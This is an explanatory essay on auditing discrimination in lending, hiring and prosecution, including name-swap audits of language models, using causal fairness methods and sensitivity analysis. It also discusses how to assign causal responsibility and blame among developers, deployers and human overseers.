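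A study of felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019 found that, in 25,918 cases, prosecutors charged 51 per cent of Black arrestees and 50 per cent of white arrestees. After adjustment for criminal history, alleged offences and other details, the rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees, a difference that chance could explain. In a sample of 34,871 cases, men were 2.5 percentage points more likely to face charges than similar women.

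The estimated effect of race on a decision can be near zero even when earlier decisions were severely discriminatory. Suppose police watch 100 Black and 100 white people who behave identically. They arrest 60 of the Black people and 30 of the white people, and falsely report that 40 per cent of the Black arrestees and 20 per cent of the white arrestees resisted. A prosecutor who charges everyone reported to have resisted, and nobody else, will charge 24 Black people and 6 white people. But the effect of race on the prosecutor's decisions is zero, because the prosecutor treats people with the same report the same way.

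Gaebler and colleagues explicitly leave such earlier discrimination out of their measure. An analyst could include the arrests by starting the analysis at the police stop, but would need data on people who were stopped and let go. The approach is also hard to apply when one person makes the whole decision, as when an officer uses force, because there may be no later moment when we can imagine the perceived race changing.

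Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that perceived race can be separated from the rest of the file. A prosecutor who reads that an arrestee is Black may also form beliefs about where he lives and how often police arrest people like him. Suppose a Black man and a white man are both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income, largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, and their files match apart from race. The prosecutor may find it surprising that the white man was there but not that the Black man was, so matching the place of arrest can make the two men differ in how unusual their cases seem.

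They conclude that an analyst needs a moral view about which beliefs a prosecutor may fairly act on. For example, a prosecutor who knows that police patrol Black neighbourhoods heavily might give less weight to a Black man's earlier arrests. A study would then find that white people faced charges more often than Black people with the same number of arrests. Some readers would call this discrimination against white people and others a fair reading of the records, which seriously limits what an estimate can prove. Still, an experiment that changes one word in a file does measure the effect of that word, including the effect of every belief it prompts.

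### Audits that change only a name

Employment audits apply this method by sending employers invented applications. In the best-known audit, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés under distinctively white or Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with white names received 50 per cent more callbacks, about 3.2 percentage points above the 6.5 per cent rate for Black names. The later experiment with 83,000 applications, mentioned earlier, found a gap of 1.6 points.

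A name can signal class as well as race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite several studies in which Black-sounding names prompted beliefs about people's social class and criminal records. Suppose employers call back 10 per cent of applicants with white-sounding names that suggest a well-off family, 8 per cent of those with white-sounding names that suggest a poor one, and 7 per cent of those with Black-sounding names that suggest an equally poor one. An audit that compared the Black-sounding names only with the white-sounding names that suggest wealth would show a gap of 3 percentage points. Matching the names on class would reduce the gap to 1 point.

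The better measure of racial discrimination depends on why employers associate the Black names with poverty. If they assume that Black applicants are poor, that assumption is a response to race, and matching on class hides its effect. If mainly poorer families choose these names, employers may be reacting to class, as they do with white names associated with poverty.

Researchers can at least be clear about what they changed. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of how language models summarise résumés, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. It treats the group labels as descriptions of what the names signal, not of anyone's true race or sex. For an audit of sex alone, a pronoun is a narrower signal than a name. Changing "he" to "she" in a reference letter conveys little about class, though it may still prompt assumptions about childcare.

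### Name swaps in language models

An employer who has judged a résumé under one name can't judge it afresh under another, so researchers who audit employers have to compare averages. But an auditor can submit an application to a language model under both names without the first submission affecting the second. If the model's settings make its answers repeatable, the auditor sees both D(0) and D(1) for every application.

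Gao and colleagues used this method on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applications for real entry-level jobs. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name. For 13 of the models, a further 48,048 pairs compared male and female names. The table gives results for five models, in percentage points.

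| Model | Lead of white-sounding over Black-sounding names | Lead of male over female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured white-sounding names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-sounding names by a statistically significant margin, the largest being 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B, though two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Most of the later models also favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models reversed the old bias. This is plausible, but only one of the models they tested was from 2023, and they did not compare training methods.

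The average gaps understate how often changing the name changed the decision, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers for the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. The published figures imply that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the white-sounding one. A rule for individuals, such as counterfactual fairness, would count both kinds. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with race, because a model might also respond differently to two white-sounding names. Swapping names within the same group would show how often this happens.

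Other audits have reached different conclusions. In a preregistered study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage decisions using applications that differed only by name. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking for a rating instead of a ranking produced effects that were similar in size to the demographic ones.

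Sample size could explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues' estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo, based on 24,024 pairs, has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. With 1,000 pairs, it would be about 1.5 points, too wide to detect most of the gaps they found in later models. But sample size can't explain all the conflicts. The same summary describes an audit with more than 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names, and another in which Black women received the least advantageous advice across 42 prompt templates. An employer therefore can't safely rely on an audit of a different model, or even of the same model with a different prompt.

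A model that passes a name-swap audit may still treat applicants differently by race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose of résumés can reveal demographic identity even after the identifying details are removed. If the rest of an application already suggests that its writer is Black, a white-sounding name may change the model's decision so little that the audit finds no effect.

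## When the causal graph is uncertain

The lender example supplied its own causal graph, so there was nothing to dispute, but an auditor of a real lender has to draw one. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of doubt about such a graph. The data may leave out a factor that influences the decision and differs between the groups. The auditor may not know whether an arrow exists or which way it points. People who accept the same graph may also disagree over whether one of its routes is legitimate.

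More records of the same kind don't help with a hidden factor, such as applicants' savings when the loan files don't record them. More records help somewhat with the arrows, because they make weak associations easier to tell from chance, but some graphs fit equally well however many records there are. Different data, such as a survey of applicants' savings, the dates of events, or an experiment, would help more with both problems. Whether a route is legitimate remains a moral and legal question, which data can inform but not settle.

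### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor works out how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. The idea goes back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps. The auditor assumes a hidden factor of a certain strength, recomputes the result, and repeats this with other strengths until the conclusion changes. Experts then judge whether a factor that strong is plausible.

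Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded income and postcode, a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants. An auditor who takes the records as complete will report a direct effect of 10 points. But the loan officers also saw applicants' savings, which the auditor's data leave out. Let δ be the number of points that savings add to anyone's chance of approval, and let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of these white and Black applicants who have savings. Then

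direct effect = 10 − δ(q₁ − q₀).

| Savings raise approval by | White applicants 10 points likelier to have savings | 25 points likelier | 40 points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 points | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 60 points | 4 | −5 | −14 |

Savings, which are not on record, would fully explain a 10-point gap in approval rates if having them added 40 points to the chance of approval and white applicants were 25 points more likely to have them. If either figure were higher, the same records would mean that the lender favours Black applicants. To judge whether savings could matter that much, the auditor can compare them with a recorded factor such as postcode. If a good postcode adds 20 points to the chance of approval and white applicants are 20 points more likely to have one, postcode accounts for a gap of 4 points. Savings would have to account for two and a half times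 as much.

A hidden factor can also conceal discrimination. Suppose the lender approved both groups at the same rate, but Black people without savings expected a refusal and didn't apply. If this made the Black applicants 25 percentage points more likely to have savings, and savings raised the chance of approval by 40 points, the equal rates would hide a direct effect of 10 points against Black applicants.

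Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate the largest and smallest direct, indirect and spurious effects that a hidden factor of a given strength would allow. They measure this strength with a number, Γ. When there are two groups, Γ limits how much knowing the hidden factor could change the odds that a person belongs to one of them. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and Γ = 2 means the factor could at most double or halve the odds.

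The method is cautious because Γ doesn't limit how much the hidden factor influences the decision. In the lending example, suppose equal numbers of white and Black applicants apply, and one hidden factor determines every decision. If 60 per cent of the white applicants and 50 per cent of the Black applicants have it, the factor explains the whole gap, which is possible with a Γ of only 1.25.

Schröder and colleagues also train models to keep the worst case small. In one simulation with a hidden factor, the possible direct effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary model, from 0.05 to 0.06 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption that nothing was hidden, and from 0.00 to 0.01 for theirs. They then used a survey of US inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while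 theirs predicted similar sentences for both groups. This result is harder to interpret because the true effects are unknown and the survey leaves out everyone who avoided prison.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested a counterfactually fair predictor of law-school marks. Students with good college grades tend to do well in the entrance exam. The working model treats this as an effect of grades on exam results, but both may partly reflect something unrecorded, such as good teaching. The researchers refitted the model for many strengths of this shared cause, simulated each student as a member of another race, and measured how much the "fair" prediction changed. The change rose quickly while the shared cause was weak, then stayed fairly flat until the cause was very strong. It was always smaller than the unfairness reported for two ordinary models, but this comparison is weak because the researchers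 measured the ordinary models' unfairness as distance from the fair predictor's output, without simulating any change of race.

The predictor may have held up because it removes the total effect of race on exam results. If every equation is linear, a cause that grades and exam results share changes how much of that effect passes through grades, but not the total. The test left out hidden factors linked to race itself, which can do more damage.

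### Errors in the records

The statistical criteria need no causal graph, but they can be just as fragile. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 standard datasets for three faults: poorly measured outcomes, people missing from the data, and the organisation's own policies affecting the outcome. For example, when a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate, the borrower becomes more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one fault, and about 60 per cent had all three.

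The researchers trained three kinds of model on each dataset to satisfy various criteria, then calculated how badly each criterion could fail as the faults grew. Demographic parity held up best, and predictive parity, which is related to calibration but applies to yes-or-no predictions, held up worst. One model was trained for equalized odds on the UCI Adult data, US census records that researchers often use to predict who has a high income. With up to 5 per cent of outcomes wrong and 5 per cent of people missing, its true gap in error rates could be as large as mathematically possible.

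Small faults can matter this much because they may all fall on one group. If women with high incomes make up 4 per cent of a dataset, an error rate of 5 per cent could, in the worst case, mean that all of them have the wrong label, though real errors are probably more spread out. Demographic parity is also robust because it ignores outcomes, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks that outcomes matter.

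A sensitivity analysis also depends on assumptions. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that errors in the COMPAS reoffending records don't depend on a defendant's other characteristics, the ranges narrowed considerably, and one shrank to a single number. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others later, so that everyone can see which added assumptions produce the result.

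### Learning the arrows from data

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*). Analysts therefore often use causal discovery algorithms, which infer a graph from patterns of association.

Suppose race and loan decisions are associated, but not among people with the same income. That pattern fits a graph in which race affects income and income affects the decision. It also fits a graph with both arrows reversed, or one in which income affects both race and the decision, and no amount of data on these three variables can distinguish the three graphs. The pattern does rule out a graph in which race and the decision each affect income and have no other connection, because they would then be associated only among people with the same income. A person's income doesn't change their race, but the analyst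 has to build that into the search to exclude graphs in which it does.

Zanna and colleagues ran three discovery procedures on the UCI Adult data to show how much the choice of method matters. PC starts with a line between every pair of variables, deletes lines where it finds no association among otherwise similar people, and then directs as many of the remaining lines as it can. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Both assume that no hidden factor influences two of the variables. FCI doesn't assume this, so it leaves more arrows undecided.

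PC found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect paths, some through marital status, type of employer and weekly hours. GES also found this direct path, but no path from race to income. FCI resolved only the path from marital status to income, leaving those from race, sex and age uncertain. No path from any of these attributes to income appeared in all three graphs.

Zhang and colleagues reported an effect of sex on income through marital status, which also depended on a graph learned from American census data. An analyst who started from the FCI graph couldn't have calculated that effect.

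FCI and PC don't contradict each other here, since FCI needs stronger evidence before it gives an arrow a direction. The disagreement between PC and GES is more worrying. With enough data, both should produce the same set of graphs if their assumptions hold and their statistical tests suit the data. Adult has 48,842 records, so a violated assumption is a likely cause. For example, the dataset contains nothing on inherited wealth or discrimination by employers. Zanna and colleagues don't claim the three graphs are equally credible, and they say a stronger test would draw on knowledge of the subject.

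### Auditing and training with many graphs

Valério and colleagues show that a little knowledge can make a large difference. Their method repeatedly samples the data, runs a discovery algorithm on each sample, and lists every graph that fits. It then computes each person's counterfactual under every graph and reports how often the model's decision would change, with a range across the graphs.

With no restrictions on the Adult graphs, the audit suggested no discrimination but was very uncertain. The researchers then required sex, race, age and native country to come before all other variables, with no arrows among them. The audit now found, with high confidence, that the models treated women unfairly. But the graphs had become less certain, because the restriction removed nonsensical arrows that the algorithm had drawn with high confidence. An uncontroversial fact about the order of events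 may therefore be enough to settle some of what FCI left unresolved, provided that no important factor is missing, which this method assumes.

On the COMPAS data, the same kind of restriction gave a clear result for models that never received race as an input. Of the white defendants whom one of these models labelled low-risk, 28.8 per cent would have been labelled high-risk had they been Black, and this figure was the same across graphs to one decimal place.

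Such a narrow range shows only that the graphs the analyst allowed give similar results; the analyst may still have been wrong to exclude the others. In a simulation by Valério and colleagues, when they required only that the protected attribute come first in the causal order, a switch of group would have changed about 60 per cent of one model's unfavourable decisions, with a range of 50 to 71 per cent. When they instead did not allow the attribute to influence one of the two features, the figure fell to 0.3 per cent, with a range of 0 to 5 per cent. An auditor who wrongly imposed that restriction would clear the model with great confidence.

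*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a model without choosing a single graph. The method sorts features by whether the protected attribute definitely affects them, definitely doesn't, or may affect them. It then calculates the best and worst cases for how much a prediction could change with a person's group, and adjusts the predictions to keep the worst case within a limit. A more cautious approach uses only the features that are definitely unaffected, but it discards a lot of information. The table gives accuracy, then unfairness, which is the average difference between real and counterfactual predictions.

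| Data | Ordinary model | Only unaffected features | Worst case limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 78.7%, 0.193 | 70.4%, 0.097 | 75.3%, 0.043 |
| COMPAS (race) | 68.3%, 0.232 | 63.1%, 0.188 | 65.2%, 0.048 |
| Public health insurance (sex) | 78.4%, 0.247 | 71.9%, 0.077 | 74.8%, 0.037 |

These are good results for the method, but nobody knows the true graph for real data, so Su and colleagues used one drawn at random from those a discovery algorithm had suggested. The test can't show what happens if none of the suggested graphs is correct. The 0.188 in the middle column is also odd, because a model that uses only features the attribute can't affect should have an unfairness of zero. This suggests that the graph used for training didn't match the one used for scoring.

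Another option is to use a coarser graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) works with arrows between clusters of variables, which are much easier to estimate than arrows between individual variables.

### Agreement on the graph, disagreement on the verdict

*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) suggests running a discovery algorithm and then asking experts in the field to correct the graph. The experts would also sort the mediators into "explaining" variables, which justify a disparity much like the resolving variables described earlier, and "proxy" variables, which don't.

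Correcting an arrow in the causal graph is very different from classifying a mediator, and expertise in lending or hiring helps much more with the first. Binkyte and colleagues hold that one explaining variable is enough to justify a whole path. For a lender, this rule would justify the path from race through postcode to income, even if estate agents had steered Black buyers away from the district with the better jobs. Someone who thinks this steering makes the resulting income an unfair basis for lending would reject the rule, even if they agreed with all the arrows and numbers.

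### Matching the claim to the evidence

Zanna and colleagues propose "causal humility", meaning that an organisation should give a fairness claim only as much authority as the evidence supports. It should disclose the assumptions that matter, let others challenge the claim with defensible alternatives, accept "unresolved" as a proper result, and fit its response to both the evidence and the stakes. An analyst with the GES graph could report that this procedure found no path from race to income in these data, but not that race has no effect on income.

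A proposed document called a Causal Card would keep the qualifications on a causal claim from getting lost between the analyst and the manager. It sets out the claim, the graphs considered, the important assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds under other plausible graphs, and what the organisation did in response. It also labels the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The label applies to one claim, because the same graph may support one conclusion well and another badly. A card would have been useful for the New York mortgage study, whose main figure of 1.9 points depends on credit scores that the researcher had to infer.

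The weakness is that organisations would fill in their own cards. Zanna and colleagues give no general rule for which alternative graphs count as plausible, and no threshold for calling a finding unresolved. A lender that wants approval could consider only graphs under which its decisions look fair, while one that wants to delay could run FCI, get a graph with many undecided arrows, and report that the science isn't settled. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge both temptations but haven't tested whether cards would change anyone's decision.

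They answer the worry about inaction by saying that uncertainty about serious harm can justify extra precaution, and that failing to prove a system unfair doesn't make it fair. This is right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the auditor in the savings example sees a 30 per cent chance that race explains the whole 10-point gap, and a 70 per cent chance that savings do. Among 1,000 Black applicants a year, the lender would be refusing an expected 30 because of their race. A 30 per cent chance is far too low to justify a finding of discrimination, but it could easily justify having a second officer review refusals, which costs little and is easy to stop.

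The lender could also start recording applicants' savings. Zanna and colleagues already want an unresolved finding to specify what further evidence could reduce the doubt. Adding a deadline for collecting that evidence, and a safeguard until it arrives, would make it much harder to leave the finding unresolved.

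## Tracing responsibility among developer, deployer and overseer

Suppose an audit establishes that a biased score led a bank to refuse a loan to a Black applicant who would have repaid it. Everyone can blame someone else. The software company that built the score didn't choose the cut-off. The bank did, but it relied on the company's tests. The loan officer could have overridden the score, but she had only a few minutes for each file and didn't know how the score worked.

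When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Software makes the problem worse because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, the more complex a system is, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility for what goes wrong.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". The Irish Times (2023) reports that his paper now generates lively debate.

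Matthias's argument starts with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for what it does. If it does something the manual doesn't cover, such as exploding, we hold the manufacturer responsible instead, because the operator had no control over that. But neither of them can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, and concluded that they would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed.

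Other philosophers deny that any gap exists. They reply that somebody chose to use a machine whose behaviour they couldn't predict, and that we can blame that person for the choice if the risk was too high. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still at fault for the bite.

The second view is more convincing for a lender like the one in this example, because its score is a fixed formula once the vendor has trained it. In *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) hold that whoever built or operated an automatic and deterministic system is to blame for it. The vendor couldn't have foreseen this particular refusal, but it could have tested whether the score underrated Black applicants in general. Matthias's worry applies more to systems that keep learning or that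 choose their own means to a goal.

Matthias has suggested different remedies for the responsibility gap. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes five criteria for a purely legal form of responsibility that machines might bear. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### The overseer as a crumple zone

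When an automated system fails, the blame can also fall wrongly on a human operator who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

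One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water. The operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe that later helped to set off the accident.

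In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) describes how the car's software repeatedly misclassified her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and had put only one person in it to supervise. That safety driver was distracted and didn't brake in time, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide.

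Elish argues that the focus on these operators hid what others had done, though she doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. A loan officer is in much the same position if he or she is allowed to override the score but doesn't have the time or the information to do it well.

### What counts as an actual cause

To divide responsibility fairly, we first need to know whose acts brought about the refusal. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case. The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test, which lawyers often use. Under this test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act.

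The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a bank lends only if the applicant has a good score and the officer approves. One applicant has a bad score, and the officer also objects to her. The bank would still have refused her if only one of these had been different, so by the but-for test neither caused the refusal.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this by asking whether the act *would* have made the difference if some other things had been different. Let C be the act, E the outcome, and O a set of other variables in a structural causal model. In the version that Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use, C is an actual cause of E if three conditions hold:

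1. C and E both happened.
2. There are values o for the variables in O such that (a) changing C and setting O to o would prevent E, and (b) setting O to o without changing C would not prevent E, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. C includes nothing superfluous.

If the officer's decision were set to "approve", the applicant would get the loan with a good score but not with her actual score, so the bad score is a cause of the denial. By the same reasoning, the officer's objection is also a cause.

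The last part of condition 2 rules out events that would have caused the outcome if another event had not caused it first. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle's survival would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw passes part (a). But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and again imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives even though Billy threw. His throw therefore fails part (b) and is not a cause.

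Likewise, if a bank's software turns down an application overnight, an officer who would have turned it down in the morning did not cause the refusal.

### Degrees of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of an act as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the act became decisive. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

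If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter could change the result alone, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have changed the result alone, while the five who voted the other way have none.

For a refused loan, the result depends on how the bank combines the score with the officer's judgement.

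| How the bank decides | What happened | Bad score | Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only if the score is bad and the officer doesn't override it | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses if the score is bad or the officer objects | Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Refuses if the score is bad or the officer objects | Bad score only | 1 | 0 |

A score can't be held accountable, so we have to look at the people who made it. Suppose the vendor trained it on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, and the applicant would have received a good score if the vendor had used repayment records instead. The vendor's choice of data then has the same degree of responsibility as the bad score, which is 1 in the first row and 1/2 in the second.

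These numbers can add up to more than 1. In the first row, the vendor and the officer each have a responsibility of 1, and so does the manager who adopted the score if the bank would otherwise have approved the applicant. This is useful when each party is trying to pass the blame to another, because one party's responsibility doesn't cancel another's, but it makes the numbers less useful for dividing a bill among them.

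The measure also assigns less responsibility to each cause when causes are redundant. If a bank consults four independent scores, any of which is enough for a refusal, and all four are bad, each has a responsibility of only 1/4. An organisation could therefore dilute everyone's responsibility by adding more vetoes. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) partly addresses this problem with methods that prevent people from lowering their own responsibility by increasing the number of their own acts that would have to change. A single vendor that made all four scores could not reduce its responsibility this way, but four separate vendors still might.

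The measure also does not reflect how much each party contributed. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving the variables weights. In an example adapted from theirs, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and either load alone would have broken it. Each person's responsibility is 1/2 without weights, but 0.9 and 0.1 respectively with them. Weights make no difference when both loads are needed to break the porch, because each act is then decisive and each person's responsibility is 1.

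### Blame and what each party knew

A doctor gives a patient a drug that kills her because she has high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of responsibility for her death may be 1, but if he could not have known of the danger, few people would blame him. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the *expected* degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting. To calculate it, we list the situations the person thought possible, find the act's degree of responsibility in each, and average these, weighting each by how probable the person thought that situation was.

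Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet. The person who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. Since nobody knows whose rifle holds the bullet, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

In the lending case, let the outcome be that the bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid. The bank refuses applicants only when they have a bad score and the officer doesn't override it. Suppose the vendor thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its choice of data would lead the bank to refuse an applicant like her. The bank trusted the vendor and thought there was a 5 per cent chance that using the score would do so. The officer believed that 2 per cent of people with such low scores would repay. Either the vendor or the bank could have run a simple test that would have raised both their estimates to 30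 per cent. The officer couldn't have learned anything more from the file.

| Party and act | Responsibility | Blame, given what it believed | Blame, given what it should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor: trained the score on old loan decisions | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Bank: used the score without testing it | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Officer: didn't override it | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Blame equals the probability of harm here because each party's act is decisive whenever it does harm. This no longer holds at a bank where the officer's objection is enough for a refusal. If the vendor expected the officer to object anyway in half the harmful cases, its responsibility in that half would be 1/2, and its blame would fall from 0.10 to 0.075.

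The last column matters most because a rule based only on actual beliefs would reward ignorance. Under that rule, the bank bears less blame than the vendor because it asked fewer questions. Chockler and Halpern allow for either standard and leave the choice to the court. The table also shows how an overseer becomes a crumple zone, since an investigator who stopped at causation would find the officer exactly as responsible as the vendor.

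### Later definitions

Halpern later simplified the definition of an actual cause. In the modified version, we may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had, and a cause may consist of several events.

The change can greatly affect how much responsibility an overseer bears. The invented lender in this reference adds the officer's adjustment, between −5 and 5 points, to the score and lends at 50. Suppose an applicant scores 40 and the officer leaves the score alone. Even the full 5 points would not have got her the loan. Under the older definition, the officer still has a responsibility of 1/2, because the adjustment would have been decisive if the score had been 46. Under the modified definition, the officer is not a cause of the refusal. That seems better, because people should not be held responsible for failing to use a power they didn't have.

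The modified definition also has odd results. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives an example about loaded guns that can be adapted to loans. A vendor supplies a bad score for an applicant. The branch can either decide by the score or send the file to head office, which doesn't look at scores. The branch sends the file, and head office refuses the loan. Under the modified definition, the bad score is part of a cause of the refusal, because the applicant would have got the loan if the score had been good and the branch had used it. Beckers considers this a mistake, since nobody used the score. His own definition requires a cause to be a necessary part of a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome, so the score is not a cause.

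Triantafyllou and colleagues found a related problem when people act in sequence and respond to each other. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin, who would not otherwise have acted, sees this and adds poison. The drinker survives, and the modified definition counts the antidote as a cause, although there would have been no poison without it. The researchers propose a definition that accounts for how each person's decisions depend on what others have done. In simulations of a card game, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method. Many decisions about people have this structure, because an officer reacts to a score and a manager reacts to the officer, so the choice of definition can affect how much responsibility each person is assigned.

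Beckers adds a condition about belief. A person who caused an outcome is responsible for it if they believed that another act would have made it less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made them less likely to be its cause. The second part covers cases where everyone thinks the harm is certain. If the vendor is sure that the officer will object to an applicant, and the officer is sure that the score will be bad, neither believes they can change the result. Under an earlier account, which counts only changes in the probability of the outcome, neither would be responsible.

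The degree of responsibility, for Beckers, is

(increase in the probability of the outcome) + α × (increase in the probability of having caused it),

where α is a weight that somebody has to choose and the comparison is with the best alternative act. Take the bank that refuses if the score is bad or the officer objects. Suppose the officer was 90 per cent sure that the score would be bad, and the vendor thought it only 10 per cent likely that the officer would object. The officer's objection raised the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 1, so her degree is 0.1 + α. The vendor's bad score raised it from 0.1 to 1, so the vendor's degree is 0.9 + α. By Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, both would have 1/2.

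This fits the intuition that someone who goes along with an outcome that would have happened anyway is less responsible than someone who brings it about. But the probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so a vendor that avoided learning about faults in its score would be assigned little responsibility.

### Errors the software should have flagged

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) deals with software that handles the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. The paper calls an error "avoidable" if the person, deciding alone, would have got the case right, and "inevitable" if not. It assigns responsibility for inevitable errors in flagged cases to the person, and for all other errors to both the AI and whoever designed the flagging.

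The scheme was tested on a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. A simple neural network made the first diagnosis, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. Sharing the work lowered the F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, from 0.896 for the "doctor" alone to 0.831. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable and 85 were inevitable. The weaker network had flagged only 2 of the inevitable errors, so the human side was responsible for only those 2.

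This is the reverse of a crumple zone, and perhaps it goes too far. Qi and colleagues admit that in 83 cases the missing flag had no causal effect, because the "doctor" would have made the same mistake anyway. They still assign responsibility in those cases because they hold that a responsible system should always consider asking for help. That is a reasonable standard of conduct, but it makes the AI's designer answer for errors that flagging would not have prevented.

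The scheme also doesn't account well for a doctor who would have been right alone but defers to the software's recommendation in a flagged case. The experiment couldn't produce such a case because its overseer was a second network, which doesn't defer to the first. Real overseers often change their decisions when they see a recommendation, so such cases could be common with them.

### Why a cause is not yet a liability

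Another problem with naming the AI as a responsible party is that it can't pay damages. Kacianka and Pretschner distinguish causation, responsibility and accountability, which people conflate in everyday speech. A cause is anything that counts as one in the causal model, such as a faulty sensor. Responsibility requires a commitment to act in a certain way and the ability to affect the outcome. Accountability requires a natural or legal person who has to explain their conduct to somebody entitled to ask. They hold that causation is necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

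Causation may not even be necessary for responsibility. Beckers points out that a captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, whether or not the captain caused it. A bank could likewise accept responsibility for every decision made in its name, so applicants would not need to work out which employee or supplier was to blame.

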